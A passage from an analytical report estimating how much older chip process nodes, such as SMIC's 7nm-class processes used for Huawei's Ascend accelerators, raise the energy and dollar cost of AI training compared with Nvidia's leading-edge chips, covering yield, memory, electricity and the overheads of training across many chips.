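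*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), published by SemiAnalysis, gives two higher values for the same comparison, 2.6 in its subtitle and 2.5 in its text. The gap between 2.3 and 2.5 comes from the power estimate. In the text, the CloudMatrix uses 4.1 times the power of the Nvidia rack, whereas the kilowatt figures in the table give 3.9. Dividing 4.1 by the 1.67-fold difference in computing rate gives 2.5. The same 4.1 also reproduces the article's penalties for memory bandwidth (1.9) and memory capacity (1.2), so the text is internally consistent. A value of 2.6 would require a power ratio of about 4.3, which matches neither the text nor the table, and may come from another version of the estimate. The published numbers support a range of 2.3 to 2.5.

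All of these are peak rates divided into power budgets, so they describe the hardware on paper and not a training run in progress.

Some of the penalty has little to do with transistors. The CloudMatrix carries its internal traffic over optical links, whose 6,912 transceivers use power to turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia announced a similar optical system for 256 H100 chips in 2022 but never put it into production because, according to Patel and colleagues, it cost too much, used too much power and was too unreliable. The Ascend 910C also uses HBM2E, an older type of HBM.

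Nvidia's own 7nm chip, the A100, provides a check that excludes networking. At its rated power, it has a peak of 0.78 trillion BF16 FLOP/s per watt. The B200, a Blackwell chip, reaches 2.1 to 2.25 trillion per watt, depending on the version, so the chip-level penalty is a factor of 2.7 to 2.9. Some of that gap reflects progress in design, since Nvidia designed the A100 four years earlier, but the figure is close to the result for the CloudMatrix.

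The larger problem is that the 910C is weak evidence about Chinese manufacturing because, according to Patel and colleagues, TSMC made the vast majority of the dies in the 910B and 910C. Huawei got around the sanctions by buying about $500 million of 7nm wafers through another company, Sophgo. Every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained contained TSMC dies. The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* reports both the official account that SMIC made the two chips and rumours that TSMC had made many of the 910Cs. Epoch AI also cites a teardown that found TSMC dies and Korean memory in the 910C.

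The 2.3 therefore mostly reflects TSMC's 7nm process. A foundry outside a licensing regime would be working with something closer to SMIC's.

### The Ascend 950 and SMIC's process

The Ascend 950, which SMIC makes on N+3, is the better test for SMIC. Huawei sells the inference version, the 950PR, on a card called the Atlas 350. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* reports Huawei's claim that the card peaks at 1.56 × 10^15 FLOP/s in FP4. The power figure of about 600 watts is less certain, since it comes from CNews' *Китай смеется над санкциями США* (2026), a Russian report that relays a Chinese one.

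The table compares the card with Nvidia's chips. All rates exclude sparsity, and the card's FP8 rate is assumed to be half its FP4 rate, as it is for the Ascend 950 in general.

| Accelerator | Process | Format | Peak, trillion FLOP/s | Rated watts | Trillion FLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 350 | SMIC N+3 | FP4 | 1,560 | about 600 | 2.6 |
| B200 | TSMC 4nm class | FP4 | 9,000–10,000 | 1,000–1,200 | 8.3–9.0 |
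| Atlas 350 | SMIC N+3 | FP8 | 780 | about 600 | 1.3 |
| H100 | TSMC 4nm class | FP8 | 2,000 | 700 | 2.9 |
| B200 | TSMC 4nm class | FP8 | 4,500–5,000 | 1,000–1,200 | 4.2–4.5 |

The B200 delivers 3.2 to 3.5 times as much performance per watt as the Atlas 350, and the H100 delivers 2.2 times as much. Huawei prefers to compare the card with Nvidia's H20, claiming 2.87 times the speed for about 1.5 times the power. But Nvidia weakened the H20 to comply with US export rules, so it is a poor basis for comparison with leading-edge chips.

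Epoch AI gives the 950PR a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in FP4, compared with 1.56 × 10^15 for the card. The difference is probably due to binning, which means sorting finished chips by quality. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes many variants of the 950, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. Only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the target specification. The rest have defects, are too slow or use too much power. Huawei pairs the weaker dies with the weaker memory and sells them as lesser versions. If the full chip also ran on 600 watts, which seems optimistic, its penalty against the B200 would be a factor of 2.5 to 2.7.

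Shan and Patel also tested a 950PR with 28 matrix cores. Its monitoring software reported 203 watts with no program running, about a third of the Atlas 350's stated power. This is a single reading from a different variant, but a high idle draw would waste a lot of energy in training, where accelerators spend much of their time waiting. The other tests timed how long a core took to fetch data from memory. The delay was about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 blocks of work running at once, 182 with 56, and 391 with 64. It jumped at 64 because the chip apparently has 56 vector cores, so the last blocks had to wait for a second turn. These timings show how the chip is laid out, but they can't be converted into FLOP per joule.

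Huawei's chip trails Nvidia's by less on a real workload than in peak specifications. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* relays speeds that the AI developer DeepSeek reported for the 950DT, the version with faster memory. The most relevant is for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads its prompt, because prefill, like training, depends mainly on arithmetic. One 950DT processed 26,030 tokens per second, and one Blackwell-class chip processed 77,740, or 3.0 times as many. The Nvidia chip's peak FP8 rate is about 4.4 to 4.8 times the 950DT's, so the 950DT came closer to its peak than the Nvidia chip did.

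If the 950DT used 600 watts, the energy penalty in prefill would be only 1.5 to 1.8, but its faster memory probably pushes consumption higher. DeepSeek also rewrote much of its software for the Ascend, and prefill, unlike training, needs no backward pass or exchange of training updates. TecnoAndroid cautions that the gap remains in pretraining, where raw computing power matters most. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely too heavily on peak rates.

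Phone chips provide the only other direct evidence on N+3. Huxiu's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a SemiAnalysis teardown, reports that the largest core in the Kirin 9030 uses 4.5 watts. An efficiency core in an Apple chip is 20% faster at integer work and uses 1 watt, so it does 5.4 times as much integer work per watt. This ratio overstates the effect of the process, because Huawei runs its large core near the top of its clock range, where the voltage is high, while Apple designed its small core to save power. It is also a poor guide to AI training, because an accelerator can spread its work over many slower units.

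### 14nm-class chips and older

Nobody appears to have built a large, modern training chip at 14nm, so the evidence comes from chips that were new around 2017. In a 16-bit format, Nvidia's B200 delivers 5.0 to 5.4 times the performance per watt of the 12nm V100 and about 30 times that of the P100, which was made on nearly the same process as the V100 but has no matrix units.

At the other extreme, *Defying Moore* simulates a 12nm chip whose stated peak rate and power imply a penalty of only 1.2 to 1.4 against the B200. That would make it almost four times as efficient as the V100, which was made on the same class of process, and a simulation is weak evidence for so large a gain. The V100 is a safer guide to what 12nm can deliver, though a chip designed today should be more efficient.

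Nvidia's 28nm K20X has a penalty of about 150, because the B200's peak BF16 rate is about 600 times the K20X's FP32 rate for roughly four times the power. The K20X lacks matrix units and fast 16-bit arithmetic. A new 28nm chip could have both, and its penalty would be closer to the 9 to 21 estimated from the transistor figures.

Press reports describe the processors in OceanLight, a Chinese supercomputer, as 14nm-class. The Next Platform believes that OceanLight and another Chinese machine, Tianhe-3, use more power than their American counterparts, but it gives no figures from which to calculate the missing 14nm energy penalty.

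### LineShine

LineShine, a newer Chinese supercomputer in Shenzhen, is better documented. It entered the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers in June 2026 and was still first in November (TOP500, 2026). Its LX2 processors are CPUs with matrix units built into every core, and the machine has no separate accelerators.

The LineShine chip's process node is unknown. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) names neither the process nor the manufacturer. Tom's Hardware considers SMIC's 7nm-class process the obvious candidate, because Chinese designers have no access to EUV machines or TSMC, but notes that nobody has documented the chip.

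The TOP500 ranking uses a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations in FP64, a 64-bit format that scientific work needs but AI training does not. TOP500 lists LineShine at 52.07 billion FLOP/s per watt and El Capitan, an American machine that uses AMD accelerators with 5nm-class computing dies, at 60.94 billion. These figures were measured on running systems rather than taken from data sheets, and they imply that LineShine uses only about 1.2 times as much energy as El Capitan for the same computation.

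The penalty grows at lower numerical precision. On a mixed-precision benchmark that is closer to AI training, LineShine reaches 7.92 × 10^18 FLOP/s and El Capitan 16.7 × 10^18, according to Tom's Hardware. If each machine drew the same power as in the FP64 test (about 42 MW for LineShine and 30 MW for El Capitan), El Capitan would deliver 3.0 times the performance per watt of LineShine.

The design of the LX2 explains much of the change. Dongarra gives it a peak of 60.3 trillion FLOP/s in FP64 and 241.2 trillion in FP16, at 690 watts. Its peak rate only doubles each time the number of bits halves, while AI accelerators devote far more of their silicon to low-precision formats. In FP16, the LX2 does 0.35 trillion FLOP/s per watt, less than the nine-year-old V100. The ranking therefore makes LineShine look much better for training AI than it is.

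### The trend across AI supercomputers

Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers provide a cross-check that does not depend on a single pair of chips. Their performance per watt has risen by a factor of about 1.34 a year, which means it doubles roughly every two years and five months. The penalty for hardware that is n years behind is then

energy penalty = 1.34^n

A four-year lag corresponds to a performance-per-watt penalty of 3.2 times, and an eight-year lag to 10 times. Epoch AI puts Huawei's chips about four years behind Nvidia's in performance, and the Atlas 350's penalty of 3.2 to 3.5 times against the B200 closely matches the penalty for that lag. The CloudMatrix's penalty of 2.3 times corresponds to a lag of just under three years.

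Performance per watt of Nvidia's chips improved a little more slowly than the formula predicts. From the A100 to the B200, a span of four years, the formula predicts a 3.2-fold gain, but the rated figures give 2.7 to 2.9. From the V100 to the B200, a span of seven years, it predicts a 7.8-fold gain, but the rated figures give 5.0 to 5.4. The formula fits scientific computing more closely. Sunway TaihuLight, the Chinese machine that topped the TOP500 ranking in 2016, achieved about 6.1 billion FP64 FLOP/s per watt according to Dongarra's figures, and El Capitan, which is eight years newer, is ten times as efficient.

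The trend in performance per watt reflects improvements in both manufacturing and chip design. It is therefore a suitable measure of the penalty for an actor who has to use old chips, but it overstates the penalty for one who can make a new design on an old process.

### Rubin and the moving leading edge

Most of the accelerator comparisons so far use Blackwell, which Nvidia is already replacing. Nvidia claims that Blackwell's successor, Rubin, delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt. Multiplying that by the CloudMatrix's penalty of 2.3 would give a penalty of about 12, but that is valid only if both figures cover the same kind of workload in the same number format. Epoch AI quotes Nvidia's claim without specifying the workload or the format.

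Better transistors can explain only a small part of the improvement. TSMC's claimed power savings from 5nm to 3nm amount to a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 to 4 from other causes. Some of that may be real progress in chip design and networking. Some may come from shorter number formats or from an inference task that benefits from faster memory, neither of which would help a BF16 training run as much.

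A more cautious estimate for training multiplies the penalties relative to Blackwell by 1.3 to 1.8. The lower factor is the low end of TSMC's saving, and the upper is two years of improvement at the supercomputer trend. This gives 7nm-class hardware a penalty of about 3 to 6 times relative to Rubin. The penalty could be higher if Nvidia's claim holds for training.

### Energy penalties by node

The energy penalties in the table compare chips using the same number format, except at 28nm, where the old chip has to use FP32. The 7nm range against Blackwell combines a system-level figure for the CloudMatrix with chip- or card-level figures for the A100 and Atlas 350. The other ranges for existing hardware are for single chips.

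| Node of the older chip | Existing hardware against Blackwell (from published ratings) | Existing hardware against Rubin (extrapolated) | New design against a 3nm chip (extrapolated from transistor figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7nm class | 2.3–3.5 | 3–6 | 1.9–2.2 |
| 14nm class, with matrix units | 5.0–5.4 | 7–10 | 4.2–6.3 |
| 28nm | about 150 | 200–270 | 9–21 |

The last column assumes that the older chip has an equally good design, and it counts only transistors. Differences in number format can add to any of these penalties. In 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* described the 950PR as the only Chinese-made AI processor with FP8. Training in FP8 on Blackwell runs at twice the BF16 rate, but training on a CloudMatrix has to use BF16, so the CloudMatrix's penalty rises from 2.3 to 4.6. The V100's rises to between 10 and 11.

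## Cost per unit of computing on older nodes

At market prices, a leading-edge accelerator costs about ten times as much as the electricity it uses in its lifetime, so tripling electricity use alone would raise the cost of a training run by much less than a factor of three. The cost penalty of older nodes depends mostly on the amount of computing per dollar of hardware, and they compare better with leading-edge nodes on that measure than on energy use.

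For one accelerator, the cost of computing is

cost per FLOP = (purchase price + lifetime electricity) ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds of use)

The purchase price covers the processor dies, memory, packaging, design work and the seller's margin. For the dies,

cost per working die = wafer price ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the H100's performance at about 10^18 FLOP per year for each dollar of its $30,000 price. At 40% utilisation, a one-year training run of 10^26 FLOP needs $250 million worth of H100s. If the chips last five years, the run uses up a fifth of their value, or $50 million. Its electricity costs about $5 million at the chips' rated power and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. This estimate holds only for small purchases. A large cluster also needs cooling, power equipment, fast networking and staff, and *GATE* assumes that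 very large orders push up prices throughout the supply chain.

### What the foundry charges

In a 2020 CSET report, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann estimated TSMC's price per wafer at each node and the resulting price of one large chip. The table gives their figures, except the last column, which is the wafer price divided by the chip price.

| Node | Investment in capacity for one wafer a year | Capital consumed per wafer | Other costs and markup | Wafer price | Price per chip | Chips per wafer |
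|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12nm | $11,220 | $993 | $2,990 | $3,984 | $331 | 12 |
| 10nm | $13,169 | $1,494 | $4,498 | $5,992 | $274 | 22 |
| 7nm | $14,267 | $2,330 | $7,016 | $9,346 | $233 | 40 |
| 5nm | $16,746 | $4,235 | $12,753 | $16,988 | $238 | 71 |

A 5nm wafer costs 82% more than a 7nm one, but it holds 78% more chips, so the price per chip is almost the same. The number of chips per wafer rises roughly in line with transistor density, which implies that the chip has the same number of transistors at every node and is larger at older ones. If it covers about 600 square millimetres at 5nm, it would need more than 3,000 at 16/12nm. The largest die a lithography machine can print is about 850 square millimetres, so the $331 "chip" at 16/12nm would have to be at least four dies.

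These prices understate what older-node chips would cost from new factories, because TSMC had already partly paid off its older factories. At every node, other costs and markup come to three times the capital consumed, so the wafer price depends heavily on how fast the foundry writes off its machines. In 2020, the capital consumed was 25% of the investment at 5nm, 16% at 7nm and only 9% at 16/12nm. If a country had to build new factories for the older nodes and consumed capital at the 5nm rate of 25%, the 7nm chip would cost about $360 (1.5 times the price of the 5nm chip) and the 16/12nm chip about $950 (4 times).

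A later estimate is less favourable to 7nm. *Defying Moore* puts the relative cost of a transistor at 1.00 for 12nm, 0.62 for 7nm, 0.52 for 5nm and 0.50 for 3nm. A 7nm transistor costs 24% more than a 3nm one, and a 12nm transistor costs twice as much. Older transistors are also slower. If designers used each node's full speed advantage, the cost per unit of speed would be 2.0 times as high at 7nm as at 3nm, and 4.4 times as high at 12nm. Power limits prevent them from using all of that speed, so the actual penalty for silicon probably lies between the per-transistor and speed-adjusted figures.

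According to *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026), the cost per transistor was nearly flat across recent leading-edge nodes and is now rising at TSMC's 2nm and 1.6nm-class processes. Accelerators that move to those processes will be denser and more energy-efficient, but the silicon for a given number of transistors will cost more.

### Where the tenfold penalty came from

CSET concluded that older AI chips bring overall costs at least ten times as high as newer ones, and its report attributes the gap to the electricity that older transistors use. Such a gap is possible even if 7nm and 5nm chips cost about the same to make. CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter*, a shorter companion paper, gives the same factor of ten for the total cost over a chip's life, which it assumes is three years.

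That factor of ten cannot apply to 7nm or even 16nm chips. Total cost is the sum of production and electricity costs, so the total penalty must fall between the production penalty and the energy penalty. For 16nm chips relative to 5nm, the production penalty in the table is 1.4, and TSMC's claimed power savings imply an energy penalty of 3.2 to 4.1. The total penalty is therefore at most 4.1, whatever the electricity price or chip lifetime. CSET counts 16nm and all smaller nodes as "state of the art", so its comparison is with chips older than 16nm.

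The same reasoning applies to a larger factor of 33 between leading and trailing nodes. Buteau repeats this figure in *Compute Is Not a Commodity* but warns that it depends on the model's assumptions. It may be right for very old nodes, but we can learn little from it about an actor who can make chips at 7nm or 14nm.

### Yield

The prices above are for working chips, and an immature process produces fewer of them per wafer. The simplest formula for yield is

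yield = exp(−area × defect density)

Yield is the probability that a die has no defects, assuming defects fall at random across the wafer. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so yield falls exponentially with die area.

Huawei's move to smaller dies fits this formula. The Ascend 910C had two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them made by TSMC. For the Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei used two dies of about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason for the change. The table below applies the formula to both die sizes at three illustrative defect densities.

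| Defects per square centimetre | Yield at 665 mm² | Yield at 400 mm² | Gain in working silicon per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 51% | 67% | 1.3× |
| 0.25 | 19% | 37% | 1.9× |
| 0.50 | 4% | 14% | 3.8× |

The smaller die is a modest improvement on a process with few defects, but on one with many it can determine whether the chip is viable to produce. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that only about one in five of the AI chips SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, works, which suggests that SMIC has been nearer the middle row. Those chips use N+2, the generation before the Ascend 950's process.

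Estimates for N+3 are mostly pessimistic. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that the process is fine for a phone processor but not viable for much larger data-centre chips, because it is new and the limits of DUV will keep yields low. Huawei has still gone ahead with the Ascend 950 on N+3, using two smaller dies in each package, which TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* had suggested as a way to get reasonable yields. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* assumes that SMIC's yields are below those of TSMC, Intel and Samsung, but calls its estimate conservative and expects yields to improve as the 7nm processes mature.

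The formula also somewhat underestimates how many accelerator dies can be sold, because it counts every die with a defect as worthless, whereas binning lets Huawei sell some of them.

Poor yield adds little to the cost of a finished accelerator. A 300mm wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres. With a yield of 37% and CSET's 7nm wafer price of $9,346, each working die costs about $180, so the two in an Ascend 950 would cost about $355. SMIC's wafers probably cost more than TSMC's did because of the extra patterning steps. But even at three times the price, the two dies would cost just over $1,000, or about 5% of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. Low yield has a much larger effect on how many accelerators a country can make from a limited supply of wafers.

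### Memory, packaging and margin

Processor dies account for less than half of an accelerator's price. A slower chip is at the greatest disadvantage on memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia gets nearly three times as much computing as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory. If both companies paid the same price per gigabyte, Huawei would spend nearly three times as much on memory for the same peak computing rate. Huawei may well pay more per gigabyte, because Chinese high-bandwidth memory is scarce and export controls cut off the main foreign suppliers.

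Huawei avoided HBM in the 950PR, probably by using a cheaper kind of memory similar to that in phones and laptops. This limits the chip's bandwidth to 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. The cheaper memory is better suited to the prefill stage of inference than to training, so developers training models can't rely on the saving.

Packaging adds a second yield loss. A package works only if every die and memory stack in it is connected correctly, and a bad connection can cost the maker all the good parts inside. More dies mean more connections that can fail, so using extra dies to make up for an older node's low density increases this risk.

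The H100's $30,000 price also includes the seller's margin. The price is more than 100 times the figure CSET's model gives for a large 5nm chip, and memory, packaging and design account for some of that gap. But Ho and colleagues note that the cost of powering such chips is approaching their marginal manufacturing cost before markup. Since an H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over its life, this suggests that it costs a few thousand dollars to manufacture.

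Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* measures computing in bit-operations, which give more weight to operations on longer numbers. The AI chips that customers bought at the end of 2025 averaged 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, while a chip from Google, which designs its own accelerators, reached 3.6 trillion. Better design may explain some of this 2.6-fold difference, but much of it is probably Nvidia's margin.

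### Electricity and the purchase price

Ho and colleagues calculated the H100's electricity bill from its rated power of 700 watts, a five-year life and a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industrial customers paid in 2023. Running the chip continuously for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of its purchase price.

The same electricity would cost about 13 times as much as CSET's $238 chip. The two studies seem to disagree about which cost matters more mainly because they use different hardware prices. CSET's production figure starts from the foundry's price for a die, which is far less than the cost of the electricity. A developer who buys a finished accelerator from Nvidia pays so much for the hardware that electricity is a small part of the total cost.

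At market prices, a large energy penalty produces a small cost penalty. The next table shows the effect of higher electricity use if older hardware delivers one H100's worth of computing for the same $30,000. The last column gives the hardware price at which the total cost would match the H100's $33,000.

| Energy penalty | Electricity over five years | Total cost | Cost penalty | Break-even hardware price |
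|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000 | $33,000 | 1 | $30,000 |
| 3 | $9,000 | $39,000 | 1.2 | $24,000 |
| 5 | $15,000 | $45,000 | 1.4 | $18,000 |
| 10 | $30,000 | $60,000 | 1.8 | $3,000 |
| 20 | $60,000 | $90,000 | 2.7 | none |

Tripling the electricity use adds only $6,000. A maker that can produce equivalent hardware for $24,000 or less, for example by forgoing a margin like Nvidia's, fully offsets that increase. If the older hardware uses 11 times as much electricity as an H100, its electricity alone costs as much as buying and running the H100, so it would save nothing even if it were free. These figures count only the electricity used by the chips themselves. If the whole site uses 1.5 times as much power as the chips, this break-even point drops to about 7.5 times, and cheaper electricity would raise it.

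Old Nvidia chips fall on both sides of that limit. It takes 47 P100s to match the peak FP16 rate of one H100, and over five years they would use about $62,000 of electricity, so training a large model on them would not be worthwhile even if the chips were free. The V100 has matrix units, and eight of them match an H100. They would use about $10,400 of electricity over the same period, so they would break even at just under $2,900 each. Eight chips also need more servers and networking than one, which lowers the break-even price, but a second-hand V100 could plausibly be worth running.

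On nodes around 7nm, the cost per unit of computing depends mainly on the chip's purchase price. CSET's emphasis on electricity is still right for 28nm chips and for any chip without matrix units.

### What the market prices imply

Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, which costs about $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The B300 delivers 0.34 trillion FLOP/s per dollar in FP4, 3.4 times the 950DT's 0.10 trillion. The B300's peak rate per chip is 6.75 times the 950DT's, so the 950DT's lower price halves the gap. The two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

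Huawei has not published a price for the 950DT, so the comparison depends on Epoch AI's assumption of $20,000. At $10,000, the gap would be a factor of 1.7, and at about $5,900 the two chips would offer the same FP4 rate per dollar.

FP8 is also a better format than FP4 for judging training. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, found no evidence as of December 2025 that frontier developers were using FP4 to speed up the training of large models. It lists the B300's FP8 rate as one-third of its FP4 rate, whereas the Ascend's FP8 rate is half its FP4 rate. The gap in computing per dollar therefore narrows to a factor of about 2.3 in FP8.

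Adding electricity changes the cost penalty very little. If the B300 matches the B200's FP8 rate per watt and the 950DT matches the Atlas 350's, five years of electricity for each 10^15 FLOP/s costs about $1,000 on the Nvidia chip and $3,400 on the Ascend, compared with about $8,900 and $20,000 for the hardware. The total cost penalty is then 2.4, even though the energy penalty is well above 3.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that growth continued, a developer whose older chips made training 2.4 times as expensive would pay as much for a given model as the leading developers would pay for their next one a year later.

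The older Ascend 910C comes even closer to Nvidia's chips in performance per dollar. According to IFP, Nvidia's H200 provides only about 16% more processing power and 32% more memory bandwidth per dollar than the 910C. The H200, an H100 with more memory, has about 32% more processing power than the 910C, so IFP's figures imply that it costs only about 14% more. However, the 910C's dies came mostly from TSMC, so its price is weak evidence of what SMIC can do.

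Some of the remaining gap between Huawei and the newest Nvidia chips is not due to the process node. IFP estimates that the H200 offers 70% of the B300's FP8 rate per dollar, although both are 4nm-class chips, which makes the B300 1.4 times as cost-effective. Combined with the H200's 16% lead over the 910C, this makes the B300 about 1.7 times as cost-effective as the 910C in BF16. If the B300 trains in FP8 and the 910C has to stay with BF16, the gap doubles to 3.3 times.

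The cost penalty of using outdated hardware grows quickly with the hardware's age. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of newly bought AI chips rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). At that rate, a four-year lag makes computing about five times as expensive, and the Ascend 950DT's 3.4-fold gap at FP4 corresponds to a lag of about three years. The same analysis puts Nvidia's GB300 at 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 at its launch price. Epoch AI puts the H100, at $34,000, at 17 times the performance per dollar of the P100, which cost $5,700. Like the trend in performance per watt, these ratios include progress in chip design.

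All of these comparisons use peak rates, which overstate Huawei's relative performance because its software is less mature. IFP adds that Huawei's chips are less reliable, especially in large clusters. The gap in cost per unit of useful computing is therefore probably larger than the specifications suggest.

### Price to the buyer and cost to the country

Developers who use Chinese chips do not pay the full cost of making them, because wafer prices leave out some of the government's spending on factories and research. According to DW, Beijing has put hundreds of billions of dollars into domestic chip production through subsidies, tax breaks and other support. By comparison, SMIC's record revenue in 2025 was $9.3 billion.

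That money can't be cleanly assigned to AI accelerators, since the same industry also makes phone processors, memory and car chips. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, so every $10 billion of annual support that goes to those chips would add about $6,700 to the country's cost per chip, a third of the assumed price of a 950DT. With $20 billion, the B300's advantage over the 950DT in FP8 computing per dollar would grow from 2.3 times to 3.8 times.

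A high price for Huawei's chips can also overstate their cost to China. IFP expects Chinese demand for AI chips to exceed what Huawei can produce, so Huawei may be able to charge well above its costs. When a Chinese developer pays that margin, the money stays in China, whereas the margin on an Nvidia chip leaves the country.

Older nodes would look much less affordable if the leading-edge side could also get its hardware at cost. Suppose an H100 costs $3,000 to manufacture, in line with the rough comparison by Ho and colleagues, and an older-node equivalent costs 20% more and uses three times the electricity. Hardware and electricity over five years then total $6,000 for the H100 and $12,600 for the older-node equivalent, a cost penalty of 2.1, compared with 1.2 when both sides pay $30,000 for the hardware. A government that counts the resources used on each side will therefore find a larger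 penalty than a developer that compares market prices.

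## Training one model across many slower chips

Ten chips that each run at a tenth of the speed of one fast chip have the same combined peak rate, but they will usually take longer to train a model because they have to exchange intermediate results, wait for the slowest chip and stop when any chip fails. These delays reduce utilisation. If older-node chips lose more utilisation than leading-edge ones, the real penalty is larger than peak rates imply.

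### Four ways to split a model

In each training step, the software uses one batch of text to calculate the gradient, which shows how each parameter should change.

A large model does not fit on one chip. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which hold the parameter, its gradient and the running averages that guide the updates. A model with 135 billion parameters therefore needs about 2.2 terabytes, before counting intermediate results. Storing that takes 34 Ascend chips with 64 gigabytes each, but only eight Nvidia B300s, which have 288 gigabytes each (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). Developers divide the work among chips in up to four ways at once.

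Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the batch. The groups average their gradients at the end of every step. The amount of data each chip sends is proportional to the number of parameters it holds, regardless of how much text its group has processed. If more groups share the same batch, each chip does less arithmetic but sends the same amount of data.

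Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layer. One chip computes the first few layers and passes the results to the next chip, which computes the next few. This needs little communication, but the last chip is idle until the first results reach it, and the first chip runs out of work before the step ends.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across chips. Each chip computes part of the result, and several times per layer the chips have to combine their parts before continuing. Going from 8 chips to 16 halves each chip's arithmetic but hardly reduces the data it exchanges. Each chip's matrices also get smaller, which makes it harder to keep its arithmetic units busy. Developers therefore usually confine tensor parallelism to chips with very fast links between them.

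Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks ("experts") and each token passes through only a few. The experts are on different chips, so tokens must be sent to them and back. If many tokens are routed to the same expert, every other chip waits for the chip that holds it.

Huawei's *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a typical combination of parallelism methods. The company trained a 135-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend chips, running 128 copies of the model on 64 chips each. Within each copy, it split the layers into eight pipeline stages and split each layer across the eight chips of one server. Splitting individual layers, called tensor parallelism, needs the most bandwidth, so that traffic stayed on the fast links inside the server. The rest went between servers over links of 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second.

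The best way to split training across chips depends on the model and the network, and is hard to predict for a very large cluster. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) presents a tool that estimates utilisation for each possible split, but tests it against real measurements only on 32 to 512 GPUs.

### The limit on batch size

The simplest way to use more chips is to increase the batch, the amount of text processed in each training step. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond some size the extra accuracy barely speeds up learning, and the run needs more computation to reach the same result. Beyond that size, adding chips means giving each one a smaller share of the same batch.

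*Pangu Ultra* gives a formula for the time a simple pipeline wastes:

idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + pieces of work per copy)

Huawei used batches of up to 2,048 text sequences, so each of the 128 copies got 16. With eight stages, the idle share is 7 ÷ 23, or 30%. Huawei reduced this to 6.8% by giving each chip six smaller slices of the model instead of one large one, so that work reached the last chip sooner. The table applies the same arithmetic to larger clusters with the same batch size and number of stages.

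| Chips | Copies | Sequences per copy | Idle share, simple pipeline | Idle share, six slices per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 128 | 16 | 30% | 7% |
| 16,384 | 256 | 8 | 47% | 13% |
| 32,768 | 512 | 4 | 64% | over 50% |

A developer would change how the model is split across chips rather than waste half the cluster. Using fewer pipeline stages would reduce the waste, but each chip would then have to hold more of the model, which is difficult with 64 gigabytes of memory.

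The gradient exchange also takes up a larger share of each step as chips are added. If Huawei's chips were Ascend 910Bs with a peak of 376 trillion FLOP/s, each step took a little over four seconds. Exchanging 16-bit gradients over the 200-gigabit links takes about a third of a second, or 8% of the step. With four times as many chips, the arithmetic would take about 1.1 seconds, but the exchange would still take a third of a second. Software can hide some of this delay by sending data while the chips are calculating, but adding chips shortens the calculation time available for this.

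Results from a different machine are more encouraging. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained a 220-billion-parameter model on an American supercomputer built from Intel GPUs. They kept about 90% of the speed per tile when scaling from 384 GPU tiles to 12,288, a 32-fold increase. The 90% figure is relative to their own smaller run, however, so utilisation could have been low in both.

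### More chips, more interruptions

In an ordinary training run, all the chips advance together, so one failure can stop the whole cluster. If each chip fails at the same average rate, a cluster with five times as many chips stops five times as often. The software saves the state of the run at intervals, and after a failure it goes back to the last save. The loss is roughly

share of time lost = saving time ÷ interval + (interval ÷ 2 + restart time) ÷ time between failures

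Suppose each chip fails once every 50,000 hours, saving the model's progress takes 30 seconds and restarting after a failure takes five minutes. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, a chip failure then interrupts training every five hours. If the cluster saves every 20 minutes, it loses about 7.5% of its time. A cluster of 50,000 chips is interrupted every hour and loses 27.5%, or 21% if it saves every eight minutes. Spare chips and faster restarts would reduce these losses, and less reliable chips would increase them.

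Leading-edge chips also lose useful work to restarts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% during steady pretraining on Nvidia B300s, but an average of 18% because the system ran slowly for a while after each restart. These slow periods reduced useful work by a seventh. The average covers only the steps that the chips executed, so any downtime after a failure would add to the loss.

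### Huang's argument and Corvino's reply

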